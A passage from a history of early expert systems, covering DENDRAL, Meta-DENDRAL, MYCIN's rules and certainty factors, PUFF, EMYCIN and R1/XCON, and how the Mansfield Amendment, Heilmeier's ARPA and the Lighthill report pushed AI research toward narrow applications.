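A later critical review, *Dendral and Meta-Dendral*, called the comparisons with chemists unrealistic. People in those comparisons had to identify a molecule from its composition and mass spectrum alone, while a working chemist usually also knows where a sample came from and how it was isolated. The review found only about eight published applications of CONGEN and suggested that chemists had little reason to use it. A graduate student studying natural products might find three or four new compounds a year, and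 determining their structures was the only stimulating part of the job. The review also argued that CONGEN had essentially no AI in it, so even wide use would not have shown that AI methods worked.

DENDRAL's designers eventually acknowledged many of its limits. In a 1993 history, Lindsay and colleagues, including Feigenbaum, Buchanan and Lederberg, compared the full program's performance with that of non-expert chemists and called its effect on organic chemistry "quite limited". The group had also informally checked about a dozen published papers. DENDRAL often found other structures that fitted the published evidence, but the chemist's answer was right in all but one case. They concluded that CONGEN was most useful when it produced between a dozen and a hundred candidate structures. With fewer, the chemist could probably have solved the problem alone, and with a thousand or more the problem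 was still virtually unsolved.

The later account is more credible than the 1977 claims because it goes against the interests of the people who gave it. DENDRAL did difficult chemistry, and did it well for a few families of compounds, but it never became a standard laboratory tool.

### Meta-DENDRAL and the knowledge bottleneck

Most of the specialist rules came from Carl Djerassi, a leading mass spectrometrist who had also helped develop the birth control pill, and from chemists in his laboratory. Feigenbaum recalled in 2007 that the group recruited Djerassi by deliberately showing him poor results. When Djerassi called them stupid, they asked what he knew about mass spectrometry that they did not. He then gave them a series of chemical families to work through. Buchanan met almost daily with Alan Duffield, one of Djerassi's chemists, to turn what Duffield knew into rules. Feigenbaum named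 this kind of work knowledge engineering.

Encoding the chemists' knowledge was slow because nobody had fully written it down. It had to be gathered through interviews, which faster computers did not shorten. Each new family of compounds needed its own rules, and the complete program took thousands of hours of work. Feigenbaum and colleagues had suggested in 1971 that learning how to acquire rules might matter more than adding another set of them. By 1977 Feigenbaum was calling the acquisition of knowledge "the bottleneck problem" in building programs for practical use, an early statement of what AI researchers later called the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

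The group's response was Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules from the spectra of molecules whose structures chemists already knew. It had three steps:

1. It explained each peak in each spectrum as the result of one or more possible breaks, and added up the evidence for every kind of break.
2. It searched for rules that fitted this evidence. The search began with the most general rule possible, roughly that anything can break off anything, and made the pattern of atoms more specific at each level. The program abandoned a line of search when it had no evidence to support it, and stopped when a rule applied to too few molecules.
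3. It tested the surviving rules against cases where the predicted break did not occur. It merged rules that rested on the same evidence and made others narrower or broader to improve the fit.

In some tests, Meta-DENDRAL reproduced rules that the group had earlier obtained from chemists. It also found rules for a class of ringed molecules whose behaviour chemists had not fully worked out. Experts judged these rules excellent, and a chemistry journal published them in 1976. Feigenbaum later recalled that the program got credit only in a footnote.

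*Dendral and Meta-Dendral* denies that the program ever derived new knowledge. This seems too harsh if chemists had not already worked out the rules, but the review's practical objection is stronger. Meta-DENDRAL favoured rules for breaks that were common among its examples, and such rules were usually poor at telling similar molecules apart. Feigenbaum acknowledged that the program had worked for only one narrow class of steroids, the ketoandrostanes. It also depended on the earlier interviews, because years of work with chemists had taught the group what form a useful rule should take. Meta-DENDRAL therefore showed that a program could acquire some specialist knowledge from data, but it did not remove the bottleneck.

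### From good chemistry to a model for AI

In 1967, people asked, with some reason, what DENDRAL had to do with AI. Its basic method of generating and testing candidates was familiar from the field's first decade, and most of what was new was chemistry. The group had also published almost nothing for AI researchers. Feigenbaum wrote a paper for them in 1968 but later doubted that many had finished it, because it contained so much chemical detail.

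That paper described a series of experiments that began around 1966. The group kept adding chemical knowledge while changing the search method very little, and Feigenbaum recalled that the answers kept getting better. He drew the knowledge principle from this result and thought it was the most important discovery of his career. A researcher who expected progress to come from better reasoning methods could see the same result as an improvement in the chemistry alone.

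By 1977, when Goldstein and Papert announced a shift in paradigm, Feigenbaum was describing DENDRAL as an early sign of the change. He also thought it had helped AI's credibility at a "critical juncture" by showing that its tools could produce useful programs, if only in narrow specialties. *Dendral and Meta-Dendral* also states that the project became a model for applied AI. Lindsay and colleagues concluded that DENDRAL's main influence had been on AI researchers, and that few chemists were likely to know the programs existed.

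## MYCIN and the reuse of its reasoning program

DENDRAL could build on a precise theory of how atoms bond, but much expert work has no such theory behind it. In the 1970s, Feigenbaum's group used MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, to test whether an expert's rules of thumb would be enough without one. Edward Shortliffe began MYCIN as a doctoral thesis with infectious-disease specialists at Stanford's medical school. Newell later contrasted DENDRAL, which was built around a large search, with MYCIN, which consisted purely of rules and searched so little that the search stayed in the background.

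MYCIN became one of the best-known expert systems, programs that use specialist knowledge to perform a narrow task at or near expert level. It dealt with infections of the blood and, later, meningitis. In the first day or two of a severe infection, doctors rarely have enough evidence to identify the organism, so they choose drugs that cover several likely causes. *Major Lessons from This Work*, a retrospective by MYCIN's builders, reports that the program had 450 rules and about 1,000 further facts, and could consider 120 organisms.

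The builders kept this knowledge base separate from the inference engine, the part of the program that applied the knowledge to a patient. They had learned the value of this separation from DENDRAL. According to their chapter *Knowledge Engineering*, DENDRAL's earliest version had the atomic weight of carbon in its code, and programmers had to change the code whenever they met a new element.

### From a possible conclusion to a question

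Feigenbaum's 1977 report prints one of MYCIN's rules for blood infections, Rule 85. It has four conditions:

1. The culture came from the patient's blood.
2. The organism is gram-negative, a result of a standard laboratory stain.
3. The organism is rod-shaped.
4. The patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection.

If all four hold, the rule gives "suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.6, that the organism is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

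MYCIN applied such rules by backward chaining, which starts from a possible conclusion and works back to the facts that would support it. To identify an organism, it first collected every rule that could conclude something about an organism's identity, including Rule 85. It dropped any rule with a condition already established as false, then checked the remaining rules' conditions one at a time. If it had not yet established whether a patient was a compromised host, doing so became a subgoal, and MYCIN searched for other rules that could determine this. If no rule could, it prompted the doctor for the answer. If the doctor did not know, MYCIN ignored the rule that required the answer.

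*The Structure of the MYCIN System*, by William van Melle, reproduces parts of a consultation about a 55-year-old man. The doctor reported a gram-negative, rod-shaped organism from a blood culture, which satisfied the first three conditions of Rule 85. Question 25 was whether the patient was a compromised host, with alcoholism and sickle-cell disease listed as examples. The doctor answered no, so Rule 85 did not apply, and *Pseudomonas* was not among the four organisms on MYCIN's final list. The program recommended one drug, gentamicin, that covered all four, and calculated the dose from the patient's weight.

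Like MYCIN, the General Problem Solver (GPS) worked through goals and subgoals, but it had to find a chain of steps from one state to another, while MYCIN only weighed evidence about items on a fixed list. MYCIN's builders noted that it could have gone through the 120 organisms one by one and reached the same diagnoses, although the consultation would have been unpleasant. They were somewhat surprised that such a simple and familiar method was enough for expert performance. This supports Feigenbaum's view that the power lay in the knowledge, at least for problems with a fixed list of possible answers.

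### Certainty factors

Rule 85 offers evidence and not proof, and doctors are often unsure of the facts they enter. MYCIN therefore attached a certainty factor to each statement, a number from –1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A rule's premise was only as certain as its weakest condition. Suppose a doctor is sure of the first three conditions of Rule 85 and holds the fourth with a certainty of 0.8. MYCIN multiplies this by the rule's strength:

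0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

If another rule also supports *Pseudomonas*, MYCIN combines the two. With support of *a* from the first rule and *b* from the second, the total is:

*a* + *b*(1 – *a*)

A second rule worth 0.4 raises support of 0.48 to 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.52, or 0.688, because it removes 40% of the doubt that the first rule left. The order of the rules makes no difference, and further support can bring the total closer to 1 but never past it. MYCIN did not pursue conditions with support of 0.2 or less, because it would have asked too many questions for little gain. Two rules worth 0.1 each combine to 0.19, which is still below that threshold.

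The formula has a rough basis in probability. The builders asked experts how much more strongly they would believe a conclusion once they knew that a rule's conditions held. If beliefs were probabilities, the certainty factor would be the increase in belief divided by the largest increase possible:

(new belief – old belief) / (1 – old belief)

Solving this for the new belief gives the old belief plus the certainty factor times the remaining doubt, which is the combining formula again. But the experts' numbers also reflected how dangerous it would be to leave an organism untreated, so they were not pure probabilities. The builders eventually conceded that their theoretical justification was flawed.

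The formula also treats every piece of evidence as independent. A fever and a high white-cell count may both be signs of the same severe infection, so adding them separately can overstate the case. With enough rules, the totals become useless for distinguishing between conclusions, because ten pieces of evidence worth 0.4 each push the certainty above 0.99. The builders reduced the problem by putting related evidence into the same rule, but called their solution "not entirely satisfactory". The arithmetic worked well enough because MYCIN needed only to separate strong candidates from weak ones. Experts used no more than four or five degrees of strength, and it rarely mattered whether a rule's strength was 0.7 or 0.8.

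### Explanations and corrections

A doctor could respond to any of MYCIN's questions by typing "why". In one consultation, MYCIN asked whether the laboratory had added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, to a blood culture. When the doctor typed "why", the program printed the rule it was trying to apply, which would help determine whether the organism was only a contaminant. A second "why" displayed the rule that used this result to help determine whether the organism was causing significant disease. A third displayed the rule for deciding which organisms required treatment.

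The command "how" showed which rules or which of the doctor's answers had established a fact. After the consultation, a doctor could also ask why MYCIN had rejected a possibility. In van Melle's example, the program had ruled out streptococcus because the relevant rule required round bacteria, and these were rods.

Feigenbaum thought that doctors would not have accepted MYCIN at all without these explanations. They were easy to produce because the program only had to print an English version of the rules it was using, but this also limited them. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* recounts that Randall Davis, who worked on the explanations, pointed out that MYCIN had no knowledge of why its rules were justified. The gap became obvious when the group tried to teach medical students from the same rules. A rule might go straight from a symptom to a diagnosis and omit the steps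 that explained the connection, which a specialist could fill in but a student could not.

Davis also wrote TEIRESIAS, a program that let a medical expert correct MYCIN's rules. When MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion in a case, TEIRESIAS led the expert back through the reasoning to the step that had gone wrong, and the expert changed or added a rule. TEIRESIAS then reran the case to check the correction.

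Working from a real mistake made the task easier for both sides, because every condition of the new rule had to be true of the patient at hand. TEIRESIAS also looked for common patterns in existing rules and used them to predict what a new rule would contain. Feigenbaum's group hoped this would ease the knowledge bottleneck they had met with DENDRAL, but the builders later described their attempts to depend less on knowledge engineers as "largely unsuccessful". They thought such tools might be enough for very simple subjects, but for harder ones they still needed a person to translate. They also put one person in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

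### How MYCIN compared with specialists

In an early test that Feigenbaum reported in 1977, a panel of experts judged MYCIN's decisions. In 90% of the cases, most of the experts considered the decisions the same as their own or just as good. Feigenbaum did not say how many cases or experts the test included.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues published a more careful comparison in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979). They thought an earlier study of blood infections, probably the one Feigenbaum had described, was hard to interpret. Its judges knew which advice came from the program, which could have biased them, and they disagreed about the best treatment.

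For the new study, a physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases included bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received, which made ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that some came from a computer.

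| Source of the prescriptions | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases acceptable to most raters, out of 10 | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Infectious-disease fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford faculty members (average) | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

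MYCIN narrowly came first, with 52 of its 80 ratings acceptable, compared with 50 for the best faculty member, but the study used only ten patients. Yu and colleagues' statistical test showed that the ten sources differed, which the student's poor score may largely explain. It did not show that MYCIN was better than the faculty. In their retrospective, the builders claimed more modestly that outside experts disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's specialists.

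The comparison was still a strong result for the program. The raters came from outside Stanford and had no way to favour it. MYCIN also avoided the main fault of the treating doctors, who never missed a treatable organism but often prescribed more drugs than necessary. They gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, when one or none would have been enough in six of those eight. In the three cases where MYCIN's treatment did not win approval from most raters, it had prescribed penicillin alone, while at least half of the raters wanted two drugs.

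However, the study compared MYCIN with specialists only at choosing drugs from written case summaries. Someone had already examined the patient, decided what was worth recording and described it in medical terms, and the study did not test that work.

### Why doctors never used it

MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. Its builders had always intended to test it on hospital wards, and in 1977 Feigenbaum reported that the group was preparing it for clinical evaluation. They never ran the ward tests, and they stopped developing its knowledge of infections in 1978.

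A consultation took 50 or 60 questions, and doctors had to type the answers, including some already stored on other computers in the same building. They could not enter an important fact until MYCIN asked about it. The program ran only on large research machines that hospitals did not have, and it covered too few diseases to be worth the cost. A much later workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, says that entering data took 30 minutes and that there were also legal concerns.

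Money and staff were also a problem. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, the group found funding only for its research on AI methods, and its medical collaborators were moving on. Doctors at the teaching hospital, who could most easily have tried MYCIN, did not want help choosing antibiotics. The builders later wrote that they had been "naive" to assume that doctors would adopt a program that met a real need and performed well.

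### PUFF and EMYCIN

MYCIN was influential mainly through its inference engine. Van Melle and others removed the rules about infections and kept the parts that applied rules, explained conclusions and helped experts add knowledge. They called the result EMYCIN, for "Essential MYCIN". A knowledge engineer could then build a new expert system by supplying a new set of rules.

One of the earliest was PUFF, which Feigenbaum's group built with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco to diagnose lung disease from breathing tests. The knowledge engineers worked through 100 cases with a lung specialist and extracted 55 rules that no textbook contained. The gaps and contradictions that appeared sometimes surprised the specialist and sometimes frustrated him or her.

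One of PUFF's rules diagnoses emphysema when a patient has at least mild obstruction of the airways, at least a mild defect in how gas passes from the lungs into the blood, a total lung capacity of at least 110% of the predicted value, and a large amount of air left in the lungs after breathing out. Feigenbaum printed the results of a patient who had smoked a pack a day for the equivalent of 48 years. The patient's total lung capacity was 127% of the predicted value, and the other measurements also met the conditions. PUFF reported that the four findings "together indicate emphysema", and the rule gave this conclusion a certainty of 0.9.

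The group then tested PUFF on 150 new cases. Its diagnoses agreed with an expert's in about 90% to 100% of them, depending on the disease and on how strictly the group defined agreement. The looser definition allowed the diagnoses to differ by one degree of severity. The test did not compare PUFF's diagnoses with what was later found to be wrong with the patients. Feigenbaum considered it remarkable that building PUFF had taken less than 50 hours of the expert's time.

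Unlike MYCIN, PUFF went into daily use. Aikins, Kunz and colleagues (1983) reported in *PUFF* that the program had interpreted more than 4,000 cases since 1979, and that specialists accepted about 85% of its reports unchanged. Most of the edits to the rest added comparisons with an earlier visit, which PUFF could not make. The measurements came straight from the laboratory's equipment, so no doctor had to answer questions, and the program saved the staff tedious dictation.

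For the hospital version, however, programmers rewrote the rules as ordinary BASIC procedures so that they would run on the hospital's own small computer. EMYCIN had made it easier to find and test the knowledge, but the finished product ran without it. The rules also proved less independent than the builders had hoped. Aikins and colleagues found that changing one rule sometimes altered the effect of others unexpectedly.

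EMYCIN was general in that the same inference engine worked with many knowledge bases. Researchers used it to build systems for blood-clotting disorders, electronics and tax advice, and one that advised engineers analysing aircraft structures. Companies later sold products derived from it. But MYCIN's rules about infections were no use in PUFF, which dealt with lungs. Each new system needed its own expert and rules, and could do only the task it was built for.

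EMYCIN was also suited only to problems with a single set of data, a list of possible conclusions fixed in advance, and a subject small enough for someone to describe completely. It did not suit planning, design or monitoring a patient over time. Even MYCIN's choice of drugs was difficult to express in rules, because the program had to compare combinations and find the smallest one that covered the likely organisms. The builders wrote special procedures for that part.

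EMYCIN's builders saw a parallel with the earlier attempts to build a general problem solver, but described its generality as "strongly bounded". GPS's designers had hoped for a method that could handle everyday thinking, while EMYCIN's builders expected theirs to do one kind of task in many fields. They had good evidence for this narrower claim, because systems had already been built with EMYCIN and some of them worked.

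### The cholera patient

McCarthy, who had long argued that programs needed common sense, tried MYCIN on cases its builders had not planned for. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984), he described telling the program that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but by then the patient would probably have died from loss of fluid.

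McCarthy called such programs "brittle". They were hard to extend beyond their original scope, and they usually could not recognize their own limits. As a crude safeguard, MYCIN rejected any bacterium name that was not already in the program. It therefore could not handle Legionnaires' disease, which doctors understood only after the program was finished. But it accepted the name of the cholera bacterium, although it lacked the knowledge to treat the disease. It also accepted McCarthy's entry that a sample of amniotic fluid, which surrounds a baby in the womb, had come from a male patient.

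McCarthy traced the cholera error to the limits of what MYCIN could represent. The program had information about bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none about illness or death, and it chose a treatment without predicting what would happen to the patient. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the same lecture, McCarthy added that AI researchers had no convenient way to describe two processes happening at once, such as a drug killing bacteria while the patient loses fluid. Adding a rule for cholera could have corrected this case without solving the general problem.

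In response, the builders chose tasks that did not need common sense. Their retrospective recommends problems that a designer can define in a "closed world", with a limited vocabulary that still covers everything relevant. Aikins and colleagues chose lung tests partly because accurate diagnosis did not require another large body of knowledge. This worked for PUFF, which used information from one laboratory and produced reports that a specialist checked. Infections are harder to separate from the rest of medicine. Aikins and colleagues acknowledged that MYCIN's results often suffered because it contained no knowledge of related diseases that a patient also had.

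McCarthy partly agreed with the builders. In the discussion after the lecture, printed in *Common Sense Reasoning*, he said that the physician was supposed to supply the common sense, and that it was "not clear" whether MYCIN needed any of its own. Almost any doctor would know to replace a cholera patient's fluids. But Yu and colleagues expected MYCIN to be most valuable to doctors with little experience of a particular infection, who would be the least likely to notice a subtler omission.

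## Why funders and companies favoured narrow applications

The narrow tasks that suited expert systems also appealed to the people who paid for AI research. A sponsor could see why a hospital might want a program that interpreted breathing tests, and could check the program's reports against a specialist's. Research on general intelligence had no obvious customer and no agreed test, and in the 1970s the field's largest sponsor began to ask for both.

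### The Mansfield Amendment

The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) provided most of the US funding for AI from the 1960s to the 1990s, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of government support for computing. ARPA opened a computing office in 1962 under the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who supported a few laboratories on generous terms. At MIT, for example, a project on sharing computers spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. For ten to fifteen years, McCarthy, Minsky and Newell could regard their laboratories' research as largely free from demands for immediate applications.

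On 19 November 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to basic research of "direct and apparent" use to a specific military function. Many people worried that the military dominated academic science, and some basic computing research moved to the civilian National Science Foundation. ARPA kept most of its AI research, but its managers now had to justify the work by its immediate military use.

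Lawrence Roberts, who took over the computing office in 1969, also listed AI separately in the budget, which exposed it to closer scrutiny. The National Research Council found that funding for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford hardly fell, but demands for interim reports and tangible results grew. The laboratories therefore had to change what they promised in order to keep about the same funding.

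In *Applications and Specializations*, Nils Nilsson (2009), an AI researcher at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), gave two reasons for the field's turn to applications. AI methods had become powerful enough for realistic applications to seem within reach. The other reason, "perhaps more importantly", was the amendment.

### Heilmeier's questions

Licklider returned to run ARPA's computing office in January 1974 and found much less freedom. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes him recalling that the agency's director, Stephen Lukasik, would not accept a proposal without milestones. One Stanford proposal was "great from an ideational point of view" but had no milestones, which led to a complete restructuring. Les Earnest of Stanford's AI laboratory objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries."

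Lukasik's successor, George Heilmeier, pushed harder. Heilmeier had worked on liquid crystal displays in industry, and directed ARPA from late 1974 to 1977. In an interview, Heilmeier (2007) recalled reading every order before the agency funded a project, a habit that some earlier directors had dropped. He and his staff judged projects by a set of questions they called the "Catechism":

- What are you trying to do, in plain language?
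- How do people do it now, and where does current practice fall short?
- What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
- If it works, what difference will it make to national security?
- What are the risks, and how will you reduce them?
- How long will it take, what will it cost, and what are the "midterm and final exams"?

The designers of a program like DENDRAL could have answered most of Heilmeier's questions easily. Chemists already did the work by hand, and the program could be tested on spectra from known molecules. A researcher who wanted to give a program a child's common sense had no comparable test and could not honestly promise a completion date. The questions did not rule out ambitious work, since Heilmeier was also backing an aircraft that radar could barely detect, but they favoured goals whose success an outsider could recognize. When asked how many projects had survived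 the questions, Heilmeier could not remember, and thought it better to ask how many had changed.

*Easter Message* (Licklider, 1975), sent to ARPA's researchers that April, described the same pressure while it was happening. It reported that the agency had spent more than $50 million on basic AI research over more than ten years. When a director asked what national defence had gained from this research, most people answered "I don't know" or even "nothing". Licklider's office pointed to programming techniques and to time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. It also cited DENDRAL, MYCIN and the algebra and calculus program MACSYMA as systems that performed at the level of human experts. Licklider thought defence officials really wanted to know where the intelligent weapons were.

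Heilmeier wanted the office's work to include programs that could read Morse code through noise, pick out key words in speech and help with sonar. ARPA wanted to end open-ended funding of AI and redirect most of the research to testing whether AI could meet real defence needs. It hoped that the National Science Foundation or another agency would support more of the basic work. The AI budget would stay level for the time being but would also have to cover applications, so basic research could lose money without an overall cut.

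### A thousand words in a quiet room

The Speech Understanding Research programme, which ran from 1971 to 1976, is an example of research with a bounded target. Roberts began it before Heilmeier arrived, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs. Pierce had clashed with Minsky and McCarthy in 1961, and Roberts recalled him saying that no computer could ever understand speech.

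Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Newell and Licklider, recommended aiming for 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to continue for another five.

Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems, HARPY and HEARSAY, and the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated a third. Nobody tested a fourth, which SRI had built with another company. According to the National Research Council, HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But ARPA and the researchers had not agreed at the start exactly how to test the systems, and some ARPA managers considered the programme a failure. ARPA ended it without funding the second five years.

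People close to the programme disagreed about the reason. Licklider said that it had met its main objectives but had not produced a "conspicuously good demonstrable device". According to Marvin Denicoff, who supported computer science at the Office of Naval Research, Heilmeier wanted to eliminate AI altogether and settled for "one pound of flesh", the speech programme (quoted in Telepolis). *An Interview with Allen Newell* (1991) also discusses Heilmeier's attempts to cut back AI, especially speech recognition.

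Denicoff and Newell both had reasons to resent the decision, and Licklider's 1975 message complicates their account. Heilmeier had been "very cool" towards speech understanding, but by then he listed it among the useful things the office could do, provided that the military had a clear use for it. The research therefore needed a clear military use as well as meeting its technical target.

The target did not necessarily favour the programs with the most knowledge. HEARSAY-II, a later version of HEARSAY, combined separate sources of knowledge through a shared store of information. HARPY's predecessor, DRAGON, used statistics about which sounds and words tend to follow one another, and contained no rules of English grammar. DRAGON's developers later founded a speech recognition company, and IBM also continued the research after ARPA stopped funding it. DARPA began funding large-scale speech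 research again in 1984, and this time agreed the tests with researchers in advance. Critics thought that such tests spread successful techniques quickly but led researchers to try a narrower range of approaches.

### Medical money and SUMEX-AIM

The US National Institutes of Health also funded AI research through SUMEX-AIM, the Stanford University Medical Experimental Computer for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine. *The Seeds of Artificial Intelligence* (Freiherr, 1980), a booklet for the institutes, describes it as a national resource devoted entirely to AI applications in biomedicine. Research groups around the country shared the machine, including the University of Pittsburgh developers of INTERNIST, a program that diagnosed diseases across all of internal medicine.

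AI programs like MYCIN needed large research computers, and researchers could get access to one through SUMEX-AIM if they had a biomedical subject. This gave them a good reason to work with doctors and chemists instead of working on puzzles or robots. The practical aim was to make specialists' knowledge more widely available.

Despite its restriction to biomedicine, SUMEX-AIM also supported psychology and general tools for building AI programs, and both Minsky and Simon advised it. Thomas Rindfleisch, who directed the computer facility, hoped that studying many kinds of expertise might eventually let researchers program some aspects of creativity and discovery. The funding rules had more effect on which subjects researchers worked on than on what they hoped to learn. Practical work did not always come first either, since the MYCIN group had found money for AI methods but not for hospital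 tests.

### What Britain could still fund

In Britain, funders asked which parts of AI deserved any support. The chairman of the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician from outside the field, for a personal view. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies from other scientists. Lighthill approved of advanced automation, meaning machines that replace people for specific purposes, and of computer models of the brain and nervous system. He was much more doubtful about work that connected these two areas, particularly building robots that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job.

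On this view, a British researcher could still justify a practical program as automation or a model of memory as psychology, but would find it much harder to justify a search for general principles of intelligence that applied to both. Lighthill's examples of effective work included programs that inferred chemical structures from mass spectrometry, which was DENDRAL's task. According to an overview published with the report, the report caused the British academic establishment to lose confidence in AI for almost a decade.

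In *Lighthill 17 years on*, Michie (1990) called the result a "shotgun divorce" between cognitive science and knowledge engineering. In June 1972 the council's computing committee had recommended more support for machine intelligence, but Lighthill's plan replaced the committee's. Edinburgh's robot project ended in February 1973, and many trained researchers went abroad when funding collapsed. Even in the 1980s, officials of the government's Alvey programme avoided the term "artificial intelligence" and funded "Intelligent Knowledge-Based Systems" instead. Planning researchers could present their work as operations research, but machine learning researchers had no such alternative.

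Michie thought the split also damaged expert systems. Psychologists knew that people often lose the ability to describe a skill as it becomes automatic, but knowledge engineers kept trying to learn experts' skills by interviewing them. He favoured programs that worked out rules from examples of an expert's decisions, and said that companies using this method were making money.

He had led one of the Edinburgh departments that Lighthill's advice affected, so he was not a neutral witness. The loss of funding and people is clear enough, but Lighthill's report can explain only part of the reliance on interviews. Feigenbaum's group at Stanford relied on them without any such divorce, although Feigenbaum knew their limits well.

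### R1 at Digital Equipment Corporation

Companies judged a program by whether it saved money, a simpler test than governments used. The best-known success was R1, later called XCON, which John McDermott's group at Carnegie Mellon began developing with Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) in 1978. DEC sold VAX computers in many combinations, and a typical system had about 90 components. R1 took a customer's order, added or replaced parts to make it complete and consistent, and drew diagrams of how they fitted together.

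DEC had already tried to automate this job three times. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) attributes the failures partly to ordinary programming methods, which made it hard to see how parts of a program interacted or to add knowledge later. R1 kept its knowledge as separate rules. For example, when the program was fitting certain modules into a box and had chosen the next one, a rule might make it check for panel space.

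The prototype tested in early 1980 had about 750 rules and a database of some 4,000 parts. It made mistakes, and DEC nearly cancelled the project three times. Bobrow and colleagues partly blamed the name "expert system", because it led people to expect an instant expert. DEC instead had to record every problem and assign someone to correct each type of error. The program grew to about 3,500 rules over more than 50 person-years of work. Just under 40% of the added rules made major refinements to its knowledge, and about 35% covered new types of computer.

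By 1986, R1 was configuring over 97% of orders for VAX-11 systems. Bobrow and colleagues also reported that configurations had become faster and more accurate. Accuracy was worth money to DEC because customers paid only once their machines worked, so a missing part delayed payment.

DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year, a claim that Haigh repeats in Communications of the ACM. DEC had an interest in reporting large savings. Upkeep was also expensive, and by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its internal expert systems. But even at $200,000 each, they would have cost about $12 million a year, so the programs would still have been a good investment if the claimed savings were roughly right.

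R1 gave other companies a reason to try expert systems, and almost every textbook or magazine article on the subject mentioned it. Few of those companies had both a valuable, repetitive task and the staff to keep thousands of rules up to date, as DEC did. R1 depended on earlier public spending, since the language it was written in had come from DARPA-funded research.

### The Fifth Generation and the US response

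In the early 1980s, fear of Japanese competition led governments to fund AI heavily again. Japan's Fifth Generation project included an effort to let people communicate with computers in ordinary language. Feigenbaum presented the project as a threat to US industry, warning that Japan could overtake the United States in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. He called for "a kind of space shuttle program for the knowledge systems of the future". Feigenbaum cofounded three companies, so he was asking for public investment in a technology he could profit from.

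Britain started the Alvey programme and European governments started ESPRIT. DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Program in 1983, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. DARPA promised the armed services three applications: an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving land vehicle, and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. About 60% of the money was for industry.

US government spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Most of the increase went to applied research, which grew from $62 million to $188 million. This made the field more applied, although spending on basic research also rose, from $44 million to $86 million. The National Research Council considered the programme's applied goals extremely ambitious because they required basic advances in areas such as vision and speech.

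### Whether money caused the shift

Funding could have led researchers to favour specialist knowledge, or it could have spread an idea they already had. The order of events helps to tell these explanations apart.

| Date | Research | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | DENDRAL begins | NASA provides an initial grant |
| About 1966–68 | Feigenbaum's group finds that adding chemistry improves DENDRAL's answers | |
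| November 1969 | | Congress passes the Mansfield Amendment |
| 1970 | Minsky and Papert propose the knowledge strategy | They ask ARPA to pay for it |
| 1971 | DENDRAL's designers publish the case against general problem solvers | ARPA begins the speech programme |
| 1973 | | The Science Research Council publishes Lighthill's survey |
| 1974–77 | | Heilmeier directs ARPA |

The argument that knowledge mattered more than general methods was in print before Lighthill's survey and before Heilmeier took over ARPA, so neither can have created it. The Mansfield Amendment came before the 1971 paper, so the paper's date alone does not rule it out as a cause, but the experiments behind the argument came before the amendment. NASA's interest in Mars helped make chemistry an attractive subject, but it did not require the group to reach that conclusion.

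Minsky and Papert's proposal is further evidence against a purely financial explanation. It came soon after the amendment, but its goal was still a program with a child's versatility. Researchers who only wanted to satisfy the new law would probably have chosen something more obviously military. The proposal also shows that researchers could prefer knowledge to general methods without giving up general intelligence for narrow applications. Money explains little of the move from general methods to knowledge, and a good deal more of the move to narrow applications.

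There is direct evidence that sponsors changed what researchers proposed. Stanford had to put milestones into its proposal. In his message, Licklider suggested that ARPA's researchers embrace applications, with companies and military laboratories joining the universities. He also reported that his office was buying into HASP, Feigenbaum's project to apply AI to underwater sound, because sonar was one of Heilmeier's priorities. *A Look up the Road to AI* (1975), a note in Earnest's files dated ten days later, sets out to link AI research with the Defense Department's needs.

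Some researchers changed fields, and lost funding clearly mattered in Peter Hart's case. He had worked on SRI's robot project, and when ARPA's money for it ran out, he turned to expert systems and became known for PROSPECTOR, a program for geologists. The National Research Council links ARPA's move away from robotics to Lighthill's report and a similar US review, though the AI researcher Saul Amarel denied that Lighthill had affected the United States at all.

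A new proposal is weaker evidence of a new aim, because researchers may describe the same work differently to each sponsor. Feigenbaum's *Artificial Intelligence Research* (1975), a general briefing on the field, reappeared as an appendix to a medical grant application by Lederberg. The stated objective of one project in the application was "the improved care of the sick patient". That was sensible to tell a medical sponsor, but it does not show that Feigenbaum had lost interest in how scientists reason.

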